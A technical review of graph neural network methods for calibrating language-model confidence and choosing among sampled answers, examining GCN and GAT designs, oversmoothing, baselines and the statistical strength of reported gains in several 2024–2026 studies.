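Similarity graphs can supply the count in two other ways. The designer can include cluster size or mean similarity among the node features, as Kallem does. The edges can also supply it if they connect answers between groups as well as within them. With cosine weights of 0.9 within groups and 0.4 between them, across all ten edges, the GCN's weights add up to 1.02 for a Canberra answer and 0.97 for a Sydney answer. This difference is in the right direction but small.

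Features that differ between the groups help more. If each Canberra answer has the value 1 and each Sydney answer has the value 0, the unweighted mean over all five is 0.6, which is Canberra's vote share. Every answer receives the same 0.6, so the network must also keep track of which group each answer belongs to. Proportions are enough here because they carry the same information as counts when a method always draws the same number of answers.

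### One ranking for every answer

The GAT has another weakness, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) identified in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*. If the list $a$ is cut into two halves, the raw score becomes

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\bigl(a_1^{\top}\Theta h_i + a_2^{\top}\Theta h_j\bigr).$$

The first term is the same for all of answer $i$'s neighbours, and the second depends only on the neighbour $j$. Neither LeakyReLU nor the softmax changes the order of the scores, so a neighbour with a high second term ranks high for every answer connected to it. The features of answer $i$ can make the weights more or less even but cannot change the ranking.

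If all five Australian answers have edges to one another, one head cannot give Canberra answers the most weight when updating the Canberra answers and Sydney answers the most weight when updating the Sydney answers, because the same answer ranks first for both groups. Several heads can learn different rankings, but each ranking still applies to every answer.

Brody and colleagues' repair, GATv2, uses the same operations in a different order:

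$$e_{ij} = a^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\bigl(\Theta(h_i \,\|\, h_j)\bigr).$$

Suppose Canberra answers are represented by 1 and Sydney answers by −1, and $\Theta$ computes both $h_i + h_j$ and its negative. For two answers in the same group, these are 2 and −2 in some order, which LeakyReLU turns into 2 and −0.4, for a raw score of 1.6. For answers in different groups, the score is 0. After the softmax over all five answers, a Canberra answer gives 88% of its weight to its own group and a Sydney answer gives 77%, because the Sydney group is smaller. The output can therefore reflect the split of the votes, but GATv2 still uses a softmax, so it would give the same result for a split of six to four.

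Brody and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a lookup task in which each node has to find the one neighbour with a matching letter and copy its number. A GAT with one head could not fit the training examples, and one with eight heads fitted them but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 got everything right with one head. It also lost less accuracy than GAT when they added random false edges to real graphs. That could matter for nearest-neighbour graphs, which force edges between answers even when they are not similar.

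GATv2's gains over GAT on ordinary benchmarks varied widely. With one attention head, it raised the score from 70.8 to 77.2 on a protein dataset whose nodes have 597 neighbours on average. On a network of scientific papers, accuracy rose only from 71.6% to 71.8%, and a GCN without attention got 71.7%. A simpler network without attention beat both GAT and GATv2 at predicting missing edges. Brody and colleagues suggest that GATv2 helps most when nodes have many neighbours, though they did not test this directly. In a panel of three models, each answer has at most two neighbours.

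They recommend a plain GAT if the same nodes are influential for every node, and GATv2 if the influential nodes differ from node to node. A plain GAT therefore suits a panel in which one model is best at everything. If one model is better at law and another at chemistry, the ranking of their answers has to change with the question. A plain GAT can do this if each answer's features include its subject, since the ranking then only has to be the same within one graph.

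### Oversmoothing on nearly complete graphs

Each layer averages neighbouring nodes' lists of numbers, which makes them more alike. After enough layers, all the nodes in a connected graph have practically the same list, a problem known as oversmoothing. The network can then no longer give a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one.

Most research on oversmoothing concerns sparse graphs, where node vectors take many layers to become nearly identical. On a complete graph with equal weights, one GCN layer makes them identical, because each of the $n$ answers gives every message a weight of $1/n$ and so receives the same average. Later layers cannot make the answers distinct again, because they apply the same learned weights to identical vectors.

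Unequal weights slow the process down. With cosine weights of 0.9 and 0.4 in the Australian example, suppose the features of the two groups start 1 apart. One round of similarity-weighted averaging brings them to 0.39 apart, two rounds to 0.15 and three to 0.06. The factor of 0.39 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix $I - L$. Differences between two answers in the same group shrink much faster, to about 3% of their original size after one round. This does little harm if the answers are equivalent, because they are then both right or both wrong.

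A GCN can counteract the shrinking with large learned weights. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, proved that each layer multiplies the distance to the smoothed state by at most $s\lambda$, where $s$ is the most that $\Theta$ can stretch a list and $\lambda$ is 0.39 in the example. Collapse is therefore certain with enough layers if $s$ stays below 1/0.39, or about 2.6. They also showed that $\lambda$ tends to be smaller in dense random graphs, which makes collapse harder to avoid. *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* (2025) links the speed of smoothing to the eigenvalues for graphs with weighted edges too.

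As the number of layers grows, a GCN's output for a node approaches a value that depends only on the node's degree and on which connected piece of the graph it belongs to. Degree is a good reliability score for similarity graphs, so an oversmoothed GCN might still rank answers sensibly, but it would add nothing to degree, which can be computed without training.

Attention does not prevent oversmoothing. A softmax gives every neighbour a weight above zero, so it can weaken an edge but never remove it. In *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023) proved that, under fairly general conditions, node representations in GATs also converge exponentially fast as layers are added. In their experiments with 128 layers on six datasets, GATs converged more slowly than GCNs.

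Graph density and network depth compound each other's effect on oversmoothing. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Approximate k-Coloring with Recursive Warm Starts* (2026), one-layer GCNs collapsed mainly on graphs with nearly every possible edge, while two-layer GCNs collapsed on much sparser ones. Replacing the layers with a type designed to prevent oversmoothing stopped the collapse, even on complete graphs.

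Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers worry too much about oversmoothing. On Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers, their GCN's accuracy fell from 77.1% with two layers to 36.0% with eight. A variant that mixes each node's original features back in at every layer avoided this drop, but it scored 76.3% with both two and 64 layers. The extra layers did not improve accuracy in either model, so a shallow network was good enough.

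Similarity graphs need even less depth, since most answers are one step apart. But Cora has only about two edges per paper, so its results do not show that one or two layers are safe on a complete graph. A threshold or strongly unequal weights would help on a complete graph, as would feeding each answer's own features directly into the final step.

### Three rivals to a graph network

A trained graph network may beat vote share because it learns from labels, uses features of each answer, takes the other answers into account, or uses the edges between them. To find out which of these helps, researchers can compare it with simpler models trained on the same labelled answers.

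The weakest baseline is a classifier that reads only the answer it is scoring. Beating it shows only that the other answers contain useful information, which plain voting already shows. The gap was large on citation networks. When Kipf and Welling removed message passing from their GCN, accuracy on Cora fell from 81.5% to 55.1%. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a similar drop, from 79.8% to 55.9%, for two-layer networks.

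A per-answer classifier is a much stronger baseline when it also gets agreement features. If a graph network beats it, the network must be using information those features leave out, such as whether the agreeing answers are reliable. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same features. Attention does not count how many neighboring answers agree, so designers often have to give the graph network agreement features anyway, and a classifier without them would lose for that reason alone.

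Kipf and Welling's results illustrate how much the choice of baseline matters. One of their baselines, the iterative classification algorithm, combines a paper's own features with a summary of its neighbours' predicted subjects, so it is roughly comparable to a classifier with agreement features, although it updates its predictions over ten rounds.

| Model | Citeseer (%) | Cora (%) | Pubmed (%) |
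|---|---|---|---|
| Own features only | 46.5 | 55.1 | 71.4 |
| Own features and a summary of neighbours' labels | 69.1 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| GCN | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |

On Citeseer, the GCN beat the classifier without neighbours by 23.8 points, but beat the classifier with a summary of the neighbours by only 1.2. On Pubmed, the leads were 7.6 and 5.1 points. The value of message passing therefore depended on the dataset, which comparing the GCN only with the first classifier would not have shown.

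The remaining comparison is with a network that reads all the answers as an unordered set, without edges. Xu and colleagues proved that any function of such a collection can take the form $\phi\bigl(\sum_j f(x_j)\bigr)$, again for countable features. The network transforms each answer separately, adds up the results and transforms the total. To score one answer, it can combine that total with the answer's own features. If graph attention outperformed this network, that would show that the edges help beyond letting the model see all the answers at once.

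Attention can also work on sets. Veličković and colleagues point out that if every node can attend to every other, the layer no longer uses the graph structure. *An end-to-end attention-based approach for learning on graphs* (2024) uses this to build graph layers and set layers from the same block. The graph layers mask pairs without an edge, and the set layers have no mask. Turning the mask off gives a fair comparison between the two, because the rest of the network stays the same. A complete graph has no pairs to mask, so a GAT that ignores edge weights is already a set network there.

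The interpretation of a win over a set network also depends on the node features. If the nodes carry full embeddings, the set network could in principle compute the similarities from them, and a win would suggest that supplying the similarities as edges makes learning easier. If the nodes carry only a few numbers, such as stated confidence, the set network has no access to the similarities. A win would then show that similarity is informative, but a per-answer classifier could also use that information through its agreement features.

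## Thirty answers from one model: graph-based confidence calibration

The graph network that Li and colleagues trained relies almost entirely on agreement among 30 answers from one model. Its input records how similar the answers are to each other and which cluster each belongs to, but not the question or the words of the answers. Any gain over other methods must therefore come from the pattern of similarities or from training on labelled questions.

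Li and colleagues released a preprint in November 2024 with tests on the TriviaQA and CoQA datasets. The answers in the preprint come from two small open models, Llama-3-8B (2024) and Vicuna-7B (2023). A 2025 version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

### From thirty answers to thirty probabilities

The language model answers each question 30 times at a temperature of 0.6. Sentence-BERT, a small sentence-embedding model, converts each answer into a vector. Every pair of answers gets an edge weighted by the cosine similarity of their vectors, for a total of 435 edges per question.

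K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups, then divides the embeddings into at most three clusters. The only node feature is the rank of the answer's cluster by size, written as (1, 0, 0) for the largest, (0, 1, 0) for the second largest and (0, 0, 1) for the third. The feature doesn't include the size itself, so an answer in a cluster of 28 has the same feature as one in a cluster of 11 if each cluster is the largest for its question.

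Three GCN layers expand these lists to 256, 512 and then 1,024 numbers, and the network outputs a probability for each answer. Training sets more than 650,000 weights, compared with two for Platt scaling.

This method uses convolution without learned attention, since the weight of each message depends on the edges. A standard GAT would probably suit these graphs badly because it ignores the cosine similarities. There are only three different node features, so it would give the same weight to every neighbour from the same cluster, whether that neighbour was almost identical or only loosely related.

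Li and colleagues withhold the text partly so that the network can work on unfamiliar subjects. They also argue that a small model reading the answers would miss many errors, because a much stronger language model should already avoid most mistakes a small one can detect.

### Ten answers in three clusters

In a constructed example that shows what the edges contribute, ten answers form clusters of six, three and one. Each answer has an edge of weight 1 to itself, 0.9 to each other answer in its cluster and 0.3 to each of the rest. For simplicity, one round of message passing only averages the answers' features using these weights, with no learned parameters.

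For an answer in the largest cluster, the weights add up to 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3 = 6.7. Its own cluster accounts for 5.5 of this, the second cluster for 0.9 and the single answer for 0.3. Dividing each of these by 6.7 gives the first row of the table.

| Size of the answer's cluster | Feature before | After one weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.82, 0.13, 0.04) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0.57, 0.06) |
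| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.49, 0.24, 0.27) |

The averages now depend on the sizes of the clusters as well as their rank. If the clusters had four, three and three answers, the first row would be (0.67, 0.16, 0.16). The averages also depend on how similar the answers within a cluster are. If the six answers in the largest cluster had a similarity of only 0.4 to each other, the first row would be (0.71, 0.21, 0.07).

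Tightness matters because K-means makes at most three clusters, however many different answers there are. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Llama-3 had to name the country whose cars carry the letters BS. The nine answers they print name six countries, so at least one cluster must contain answers that name different countries. This mixing can show up in the edge weights but not in the cluster ranks. However, if all thirty answers are identical, the graph is the same whether they are right or wrong.

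A real GCN layer also takes the nodes' degrees into account, which changes the first row only slightly, to (0.82, 0.16, 0.06).

More rounds of averaging lead to oversmoothing, in which the clusters' values move closer together. The first number in the list is 0.82 for the largest cluster and 0.37 for the second after one round, 0.75 and 0.54 after two, and 0.71 and 0.62 after three. The learned weights apparently make up for this, since Li and colleagues found that ECE changed little between one and four layers and was lowest with three.

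### Labels from word overlap

Training the network requires labels showing which answers are correct. Li and colleagues assign these labels automatically with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They label an answer correct if its score against the reference answer reaches a threshold.

The rule can mark correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words have no match. If the reference is "in May 1926", the wrong answer "in May 1927" scores 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would mislabel both answers.

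### Results on familiar questions

The preprint compares the graph network mainly with two baselines, GraphSpectral, the untrained graph scores by Lin and colleagues, and APRICOT, a trained classifier that reads one answer at a time. The graph network has a lower ECE than both in all four combinations of model and dataset, even after Platt scaling has corrected the two baselines' scores.

It also has the highest AUROC in three of the four. The exception is CoQA with Llama-3, where APRICOT is slightly ahead.

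The table gives the figures, with Platt scaling for both rivals:

| Model and dataset | AUROC, GraphSpectral | AUROC, APRICOT | AUROC, graph network | ECE, GraphSpectral | ECE, APRICOT | ECE, graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3, CoQA | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.016 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.020 |
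| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

The network scores all 30 answers, but these tests use only the answer the model is most likely to give to each question. They measure how well the network separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, not whether it could pick the best of the 30 answers. Scores for whole questions, such as semantic entropy, could therefore have served as baselines, but the preprint includes neither semantic entropy nor plain vote share.

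Li and colleagues also tried rephrasing the questions, since wording influences the reply. GPT-4 wrote three versions of each question, and the model answered each one ten times, which kept the total at 30. They expected an unsure model's answers to vary more when the wording changed. The gains were small. AUROC rose by 0.01 on CoQA with Llama-3 and stayed the same in the other three cases, while ECE fell by at most 0.004. The clearest improvement was in the Brier score on CoQA with Vicuna, which fell from 0.18 to 0.16.

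### Reading the answer against comparing answers

*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced APRICOT, which fine-tunes DeBERTa, a small language model, to read a question and one answer and output a confidence. The method groups similar questions, computes how often the answering model was right within each group, and trains DeBERTa to predict that fraction rather than whether the individual answer was right.

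When asked who plays Captain Jack Sparrow's father in the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films, Llama-3 answered David Schofield. The correct answer is Keith Richards. In seven further samples, it answered Martin Klebba three times, Keith Richards twice, and Geoffrey Rush and David Schofield once each. APRICOT gave Schofield a confidence of 0.79, and Llama-3's own stated confidence was 80%, while the graph network gave 0.23. But only one of the seven samples (0.14) named Schofield, so a simple vote count would also have given him low confidence. The example therefore supports using agreement between samples, but not using a graph to measure it.

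Unlike the graph network, APRICOT takes the question as input. Ulmer and colleagues found that a version given only the question performed respectably, and that adding the answer improved the results further. The question-only result suggests that the small model partly learns which kinds of question are hard for the language model. This weakens the argument that a small model is too weak to judge a strong one, because it does not have to spot the mistake.

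APRICOT also did better in its original tests than in Li and colleagues'. With Vicuna, Ulmer and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on CoQA. Li and colleagues measured 0.78 and 0.74 for APRICOT, and 0.81 and 0.75 for their own network. The two groups split the data differently, so the original figures do not prove that APRICOT is better than Li and colleagues' network. But Ulmer and colleagues trained APRICOT on 12,000 questions and Li and colleagues trained it on 4,000, which may be too few for a model that has to learn from text.

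The preprint shows how both methods respond to the amount of training data on TriviaQA with Llama-3:

| Training examples | AUROC, graph network | AUROC, APRICOT | ECE, graph network | ECE, APRICOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.770 | 0.611 | 0.095 | 0.165 |
| 300 | 0.786 | 0.634 | 0.062 | 0.133 |
| 500 | 0.792 | 0.695 | 0.049 | 0.112 |
| 1,000 | 0.799 | 0.722 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| 4,000 | 0.820 | 0.743 | 0.020 | 0.096 |

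The graph network ranks answers better with 100 training examples than APRICOT does with 4,000, which is an advantage where labels are scarce. This makes sense because the similarity between answers is informative even before training.

### How much training adds to the similarities

GraphSpectral is the more demanding comparison because it starts from the same kind of information as the graph network. In the preprint, it reaches an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA with Llama-3 without any labels. According to the table above, the graph network needs more than 1,000 labelled examples to rank answers better. Li and colleagues conclude that their network performs well with limited data, which is true compared with APRICOT but not with GraphSpectral, which needs no training.

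The size of the ranking gain is also uncertain. The preprint reports an AUROC of 0.84 and a Brier score of 0.14 for the network in its main results, but 0.82 and 0.17 in the training-size test, although both use Llama-3, TriviaQA and 4,000 training examples. The network's AUROC is 0.04 higher than GraphSpectral's in the main results, and using the lower of the network's two AUROCs would halve that lead. The preprint reports no error bars, and its test set contains only 791 questions. For comparison, Ulmer and colleagues report a standard error of 0.01 for most of their AUROCs, with about 1,500 test questions.

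The gain in calibration is larger and more consistent. In all four combinations in the preprint, the network's ECE is lower than that of GraphSpectral with Platt scaling, usually by more than half. For Vicuna, isotonic regression narrows the gap by lowering GraphSpectral's ECE to 0.059 on TriviaQA and 0.037 on CoQA.

These gains in ECE have little effect on the Brier score. On TriviaQA with Vicuna, GraphSpectral with Platt scaling has an ECE of 0.067. If every bin had a gap of that size, miscalibration would add only 0.067², or about 0.004, to the Brier score. GraphSpectral with Platt scaling, APRICOT with Platt scaling and the graph network all have a Brier score of 0.17 there. On CoQA with Llama-3, the network's Brier score is 0.12, against 0.16 and 0.17 for the other two. This lead is surprisingly large, since the network's AUROC is nearly the same as theirs and its ECE is only a few hundredths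 lower.

ECE can be even more misleading for stated confidence. Vicuna's confidence on CoQA, stated in words, had an ECE of 0.00 but an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

### New datasets and another model

Li and colleagues tested how well the network transfers by training it on Llama-3's TriviaQA answers and applying it unchanged to another dataset, another model, or both.

| Tested on | AUROC, GraphSpectral with Platt | AUROC, APRICOT | AUROC, graph network | ECE, GraphSpectral with Platt | ECE, APRICOT | ECE, graph network |
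|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, CoQA | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.095 | 0.154 | 0.077 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The network ranks answers almost as well on a dataset or model it wasn't trained on, with AUROCs within 0.02 of those it achieved when trained on the same dataset and model. APRICOT transfers to Vicuna on TriviaQA, but its AUROC drops to 0.59 on CoQA, as one would expect if it had learned which trivia questions are hard.

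The figures for GraphSpectral cannot be right. Its AUROC on TriviaQA with Vicuna is 0.79 in the main results but 0.53 here, and only the Platt curve should have changed. A rising curve would preserve the order of the answers and leave the AUROC at 0.79, while a falling curve would reverse the order and give 0.21. If GraphSpectral's AUROCs from the main results are used instead, the graph network's leads in the three tests shrink to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04.

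Calibration transfers less well than ranking. The network's ECE on these three combinations was between 0.016 and 0.020 when it trained on them, but rises to between 0.07 and 0.10 when it is transferred to them. On CoQA with Vicuna, APRICOT has a lower ECE than the network. Anyone applying the network to a new task would probably want some labelled answers from that task to recalibrate its confidence scores. The change of model was also fairly small, since Vicuna derives from Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama-3.

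### The same similarities without a graph network

The preprint does not compare against a per-answer classifier with agreement features, in either its main tables or its appendices. The gains over GraphSpectral could therefore come entirely from training on labels, not from passing messages between answers.

After the first averaging step, each answer has three numbers, such as (0.82, 0.13, 0.04) in the constructed example. These are agreement features, which a program can compute without a neural network. A one-layer GCN then does what an ordinary classifier would do with the same three inputs. Calibration was stable between one and four layers, so such a classifier might calibrate about as well as the full network. The layer test plots only ECE, so the extra layers could still help with ranking.

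In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) tested a method similar to the missing baseline. They also drew 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures, and measured similarity by word overlap. They trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, to predict whether an answer is correct from its similarities to the other 29. Unlike a graph neural network, the random forest doesn't pass information between answers. The table shows their results on CoQA with Llama 3.3 70B. Their calibration error resembles ECE, but each bin holds the same number of answers.

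| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, untrained | 0.83 | 0.272 |
| Random forest on mean similarity and token probability | 0.84 | 0.047 |
| Random forest on all similarities | 0.91 | 0.041 |

The untrained mean is equivalent to Lin and colleagues' degree score. Training on that score and the average token probability removed most of the calibration error but barely improved the ranking. Using the separate similarities improved the ranking too. A classifier without a graph network can therefore produce both gains that Li and colleagues report over GraphSpectral.

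The ranking gain was much smaller on other tasks, at 0.02 for summarising conversations with the same model and 0.01 for writing database queries with Codellama 34B. The forest also has an advantage over Li and colleagues' network because its inputs come in a fixed order, so it can learn to give more weight to similarity to a low-temperature answer.

The CoQA labels may also be part of the explanation. Even when Bhattacharjya and colleagues used their best method to select an answer, Llama 3.3 70B got only 38% of the questions right. Vicuna, a much smaller and older model, got 44% in Ulmer and colleagues' tests. The ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 probably marked many wordy but correct answers as wrong. Word overlap also depends on length, so the forest may have partly learned to recognise wordy answers.

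In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) train simple classifiers on existing uncertainty scores and the model's record on similar past questions, without message passing between answers. These classifiers consistently beat the original scores. Their inputs combine agreement between answers with the sort of information APRICOT gets from the question. Adding the question's full embedding did not consistently improve the results, which Mbacke and colleagues attribute to its many dimensions. They do not compare their classifiers with a graph network.

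A direct test would be to train a random forest or a logistic regression on each answer's cluster rank, cluster size and similarities, using the same 4,000 questions. This would need only Li and colleagues' existing answers.

### The cost of thirty answers

Generating the answers takes far more computation than scoring them, and this method needs 30 answers per question where APRICOT needs only one. Li and colleagues took up to four hours on Nvidia A100 processors to generate the answers for 6,000 questions, or about two seconds per question. They point out that parallel sampling shortens the wait, though it does not reduce the computation.

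Fewer samples might be enough. As the number of answers per question rose from 10 to 50, the network's calibration improved slightly and then levelled off. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for untrained agreement scores on newer models. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, going from 5 to 20 samples improved the Brier score in every test, in one case from 0.246 to 0.208, but the gains flattened. According to the paper, this is because more samples measure agreement more precisely but don't correct its miscalibration as an estimate of accuracy. Training on labels can correct that, so a small sample with a trained calibrator may be a better choice than a large sample without one.

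Two seconds per question is realistic only for short answers like those in TriviaQA. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) say repeated sampling takes too much computation to be practical for models that generate thousands of tokens of reasoning. They allowed up to 4,096 tokens per answer. Thirty answers of that length would take about 123,000 tokens per question.

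No published work seems to have replicated Li and colleagues' results on newer models. The closest is GraphCal, which adapts their method to panels of agents and serves as a baseline in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*.

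## One answer from each of three models: graph attention as a consensus judge

In January 2026, Kallem compared a graph attention network with a per-answer classifier that also gets agreement features, which Li and colleagues had not done. Kallem used one answer from each of three models instead of 30 answers from one, and trained several judges on the same features to pick the best of the three answers. The graph attention network was the most accurate. It beat boosted decision trees, which score each answer separately, by about nine questions in 800.

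### How the judge chooses

The panel consists of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, three small open models from 2023 and 2024. Each model reasons step by step, in at most 512 tokens and at a temperature of 0.2, and ends with a line giving its final answer, which a program extracts. If the program finds no final answer, it labels the response incorrect but still computes features from the text.

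The questions come from four benchmarks. GSM8K contains mathematics problems, ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, HellaSwag tests whether models can identify the most plausible continuation of a short story, and TruthfulQA tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. Kallem took 800 questions from each benchmark for training and validation and 200 for testing.

The system computes a few hundred features for each answer. These include the agreement features, stated confidence, model name, answer length, word overlap with the other answers, and the model's accuracy on training questions from the same benchmark. Mistral-7B rates the coherence, consistency and completeness of each solution, including its own, from 0 to 1.

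An edge joins two answers if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Two GAT layers with four attention heads then produce a probability for each answer, and the system returns the answer with the highest probability.

Logistic regression and boosted trees get the same features but score one answer at a time. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A ranking model learns to place correct answers above incorrect ones for the same question, also without message passing. The table gives each method's accuracy, and the last column gives the unweighted average over the four benchmarks.

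| Method | GSM8K (%) | ARC (%) | HellaSwag (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 49.0 | 32.5 | 63.4 | 35.2 | 45.0 |
| Majority vote | 57.8 | 38.7 | 70.1 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| Vote over five Llama answers | 61.3 | 40.9 | 72.0 | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| Best single model | 62.5 | 41.8 | 73.2 | 45.1 | 55.6 |
| Logistic regression | 65.8 | 44.0 | 74.4 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
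| Boosted trees | 67.1 | 45.2 | 75.1 | 48.9 | 59.1 |
| Ranking model | 67.4 | 45.6 | 75.4 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| GAT | 68.2 | 46.7 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 60.3 |

### Most of the gain comes without message passing

The GAT beats the best single model by 4.6 points. Boosted trees beat that model by 3.4 points, so about three quarters of the gain is possible without a graph network. The GAT leads the trees by 1.2 points and the ranking model by 0.8.

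Even this lead may not come from the graph. Replacing logistic regression with boosted trees adds 1.1 points, although both get the same features and neither passes messages. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter as much as switching from trees to graph attention. The closest baseline for the GAT would be an ordinary neural network that scores one answer at a time. Kallem trained such a network, and also a GCN, but reports accuracy for neither.

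Majority voting is an easy baseline to beat here because Kallem breaks ties at random, and every three-way disagreement is a tie. If the models had fixed voting weights and one model's weight exceeded the other two combined, that model would always win, which is the same as using the best single model. Otherwise, any two models that agree would outvote the third, and the weights would matter only when all three disagree. Using the best model's answer in those cases would be a stronger baseline than random tie-breaking, and it would need no features of the answers.

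The gain over the best single model may also depend on the panel. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined nine models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, a test of academic subjects. One of the methods tested, a trained classifier that uses agreement and confidence, got 74.6% right with one answer from each model, slightly less than the best single model's 75.0%.

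Kallem measured how much each group of features contributes by removing it and retraining the boosted trees.

| Features given to the boosted trees | Average accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.1 | |
| Without similarity and clustering | 54.0 | −5.1 |
| Without confidence and model identity | 55.3 | −3.8 |
| Without reasoning quality | 57.0 | −2.1 |
| Without wording and word overlap | 57.7 | −1.4 |
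| Similarity and clustering only | 56.2 | −2.9 |

Similarity and clustering matter most. Alone, they give 56.2%, four points more than majority vote. They may help most when all three models give different final answers, because there is then no majority, but the reasoning in two of the answers can still be similar.

The drop of 5.1 points measures only part of the value of agreement, because the trees still had each answer's word overlap with the others. Without similarity, the trees also did 1.6 points worse than the best single model. This is odd because they still had each model's name and its accuracy on the benchmark, which was enough to pick the best model every time. The gap is about 13 questions, so it could be chance or overfitting.

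All of these tests used boosted trees. None removed the edges from the GAT, a test that would show what the graph adds.

### What removing the edges can show

Saglain (2026), in *GraphPass*, ran this kind of test on compiler optimisation. The task was to choose one of five optimisation sequences for a program, using a graph whose nodes are blocks of code. Saglain kept the node features fixed and trained networks with the true edges, no edges or random edges.

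| Network | True edges (%) | No edges (%) | Random edges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 92.2 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| GAT | 93.1 | 87.0 | 89.5 |

Removing the edges helped the GCN but hurt the GAT. Both networks had beaten a classifier that scored about 85% using only the blocks' average features. The GCN's lead came from processing each block separately, though without this test it would have looked like evidence that the graph helped. Some of Saglain's node features were computed from the edges, much as Kallem's agreement features are computed from the similarities, so the networks without edges still had some information about the graph.

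The test can also favour a graph network. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes a system that checks plans written by a language model, representing each plan's steps as nodes. The paper reports that replacing the graph network with an ordinary network made the results much worse, in several settings worse than using no verifier.

For Kallem's panel, a GAT without edges would be a neural network that scores each answer separately. Its accuracy would therefore probably be close to that of the ordinary network, whose accuracy the paper does not report.

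### Nine questions in 800

Kallem's error bars show the spread over three training runs, all tested on the same questions. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that such a spread leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for that uncertainty. For a method with accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, and for the difference between methods A and B tested on separate sets of questions, the standard errors are

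$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

With 200 questions per benchmark, the average accuracies of the GAT and the boosted trees each have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and their difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 95% interval for the 1.2-point lead runs from about −3.5 to +5.8 points.

This interval is wider than it needs to be, because both methods answered the same questions. A paired test uses only the questions on which exactly one method was right, since the others don't help show which method is better. Kallem does not report how many such questions there were, but the table shows what a lead of nine questions would mean in three possible cases.

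| Only the GAT right | Only the trees right | 95% interval for the GAT's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 0.0 to 2.2 |
| 25 | 16 | −0.4 to 2.7 |
| 45 | 36 | −1.1 to 3.3 |

The lead of nine questions is statistically significant only if the two methods differed in correctness on about 21 questions or fewer, under 3% of the test set. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) tests a method of combining 16 answers against a majority vote. Of 8,099 non-trivial questions, 366 were answered correctly only by the new method and 185 only by the vote. Together, these make up between 4% and 5% of all the paper's questions, judging by the gains it reports with and without the trivial ones. At the same rate, the two methods in Kallem's test would differ in correctness on about 37 questions, too many for a lead of nine to be significant.

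Two judges trained on identical features might disagree less often than that. Rozza and colleagues' paired intervals extended about 1.1 points to each side for most of the stronger methods they compared, but only about half a point for two versions of the same rule with different weights. On 800 questions these would widen to about 1.5 and 0.8 points, so the interval around a 1.2-point lead could include or exclude zero. When Rozza and colleagues also accounted for the uncertainty from retraining, the interval for the two similar rules widened from 0.1 to 1.2 points to a range of −0.6 to 2.0.

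The GAT leads the boosted trees on all four benchmarks, but by only two or three questions on each. If the two were equally good, the GAT would lead on all four by chance one time in 16.

Kallem does report a significance test, but only against the best single model, where a paired bootstrap gave p < 0.05 on every benchmark. (A bootstrap redraws the test questions many times, with repeats, to see how much the result varies.) The lead on HellaSwag is 2.8 points, or between five and six of 200 questions. For a lead that small to be significant in a two-sided test, the GAT and the best model could differ in correctness on at most about eight questions, which would be remarkable.

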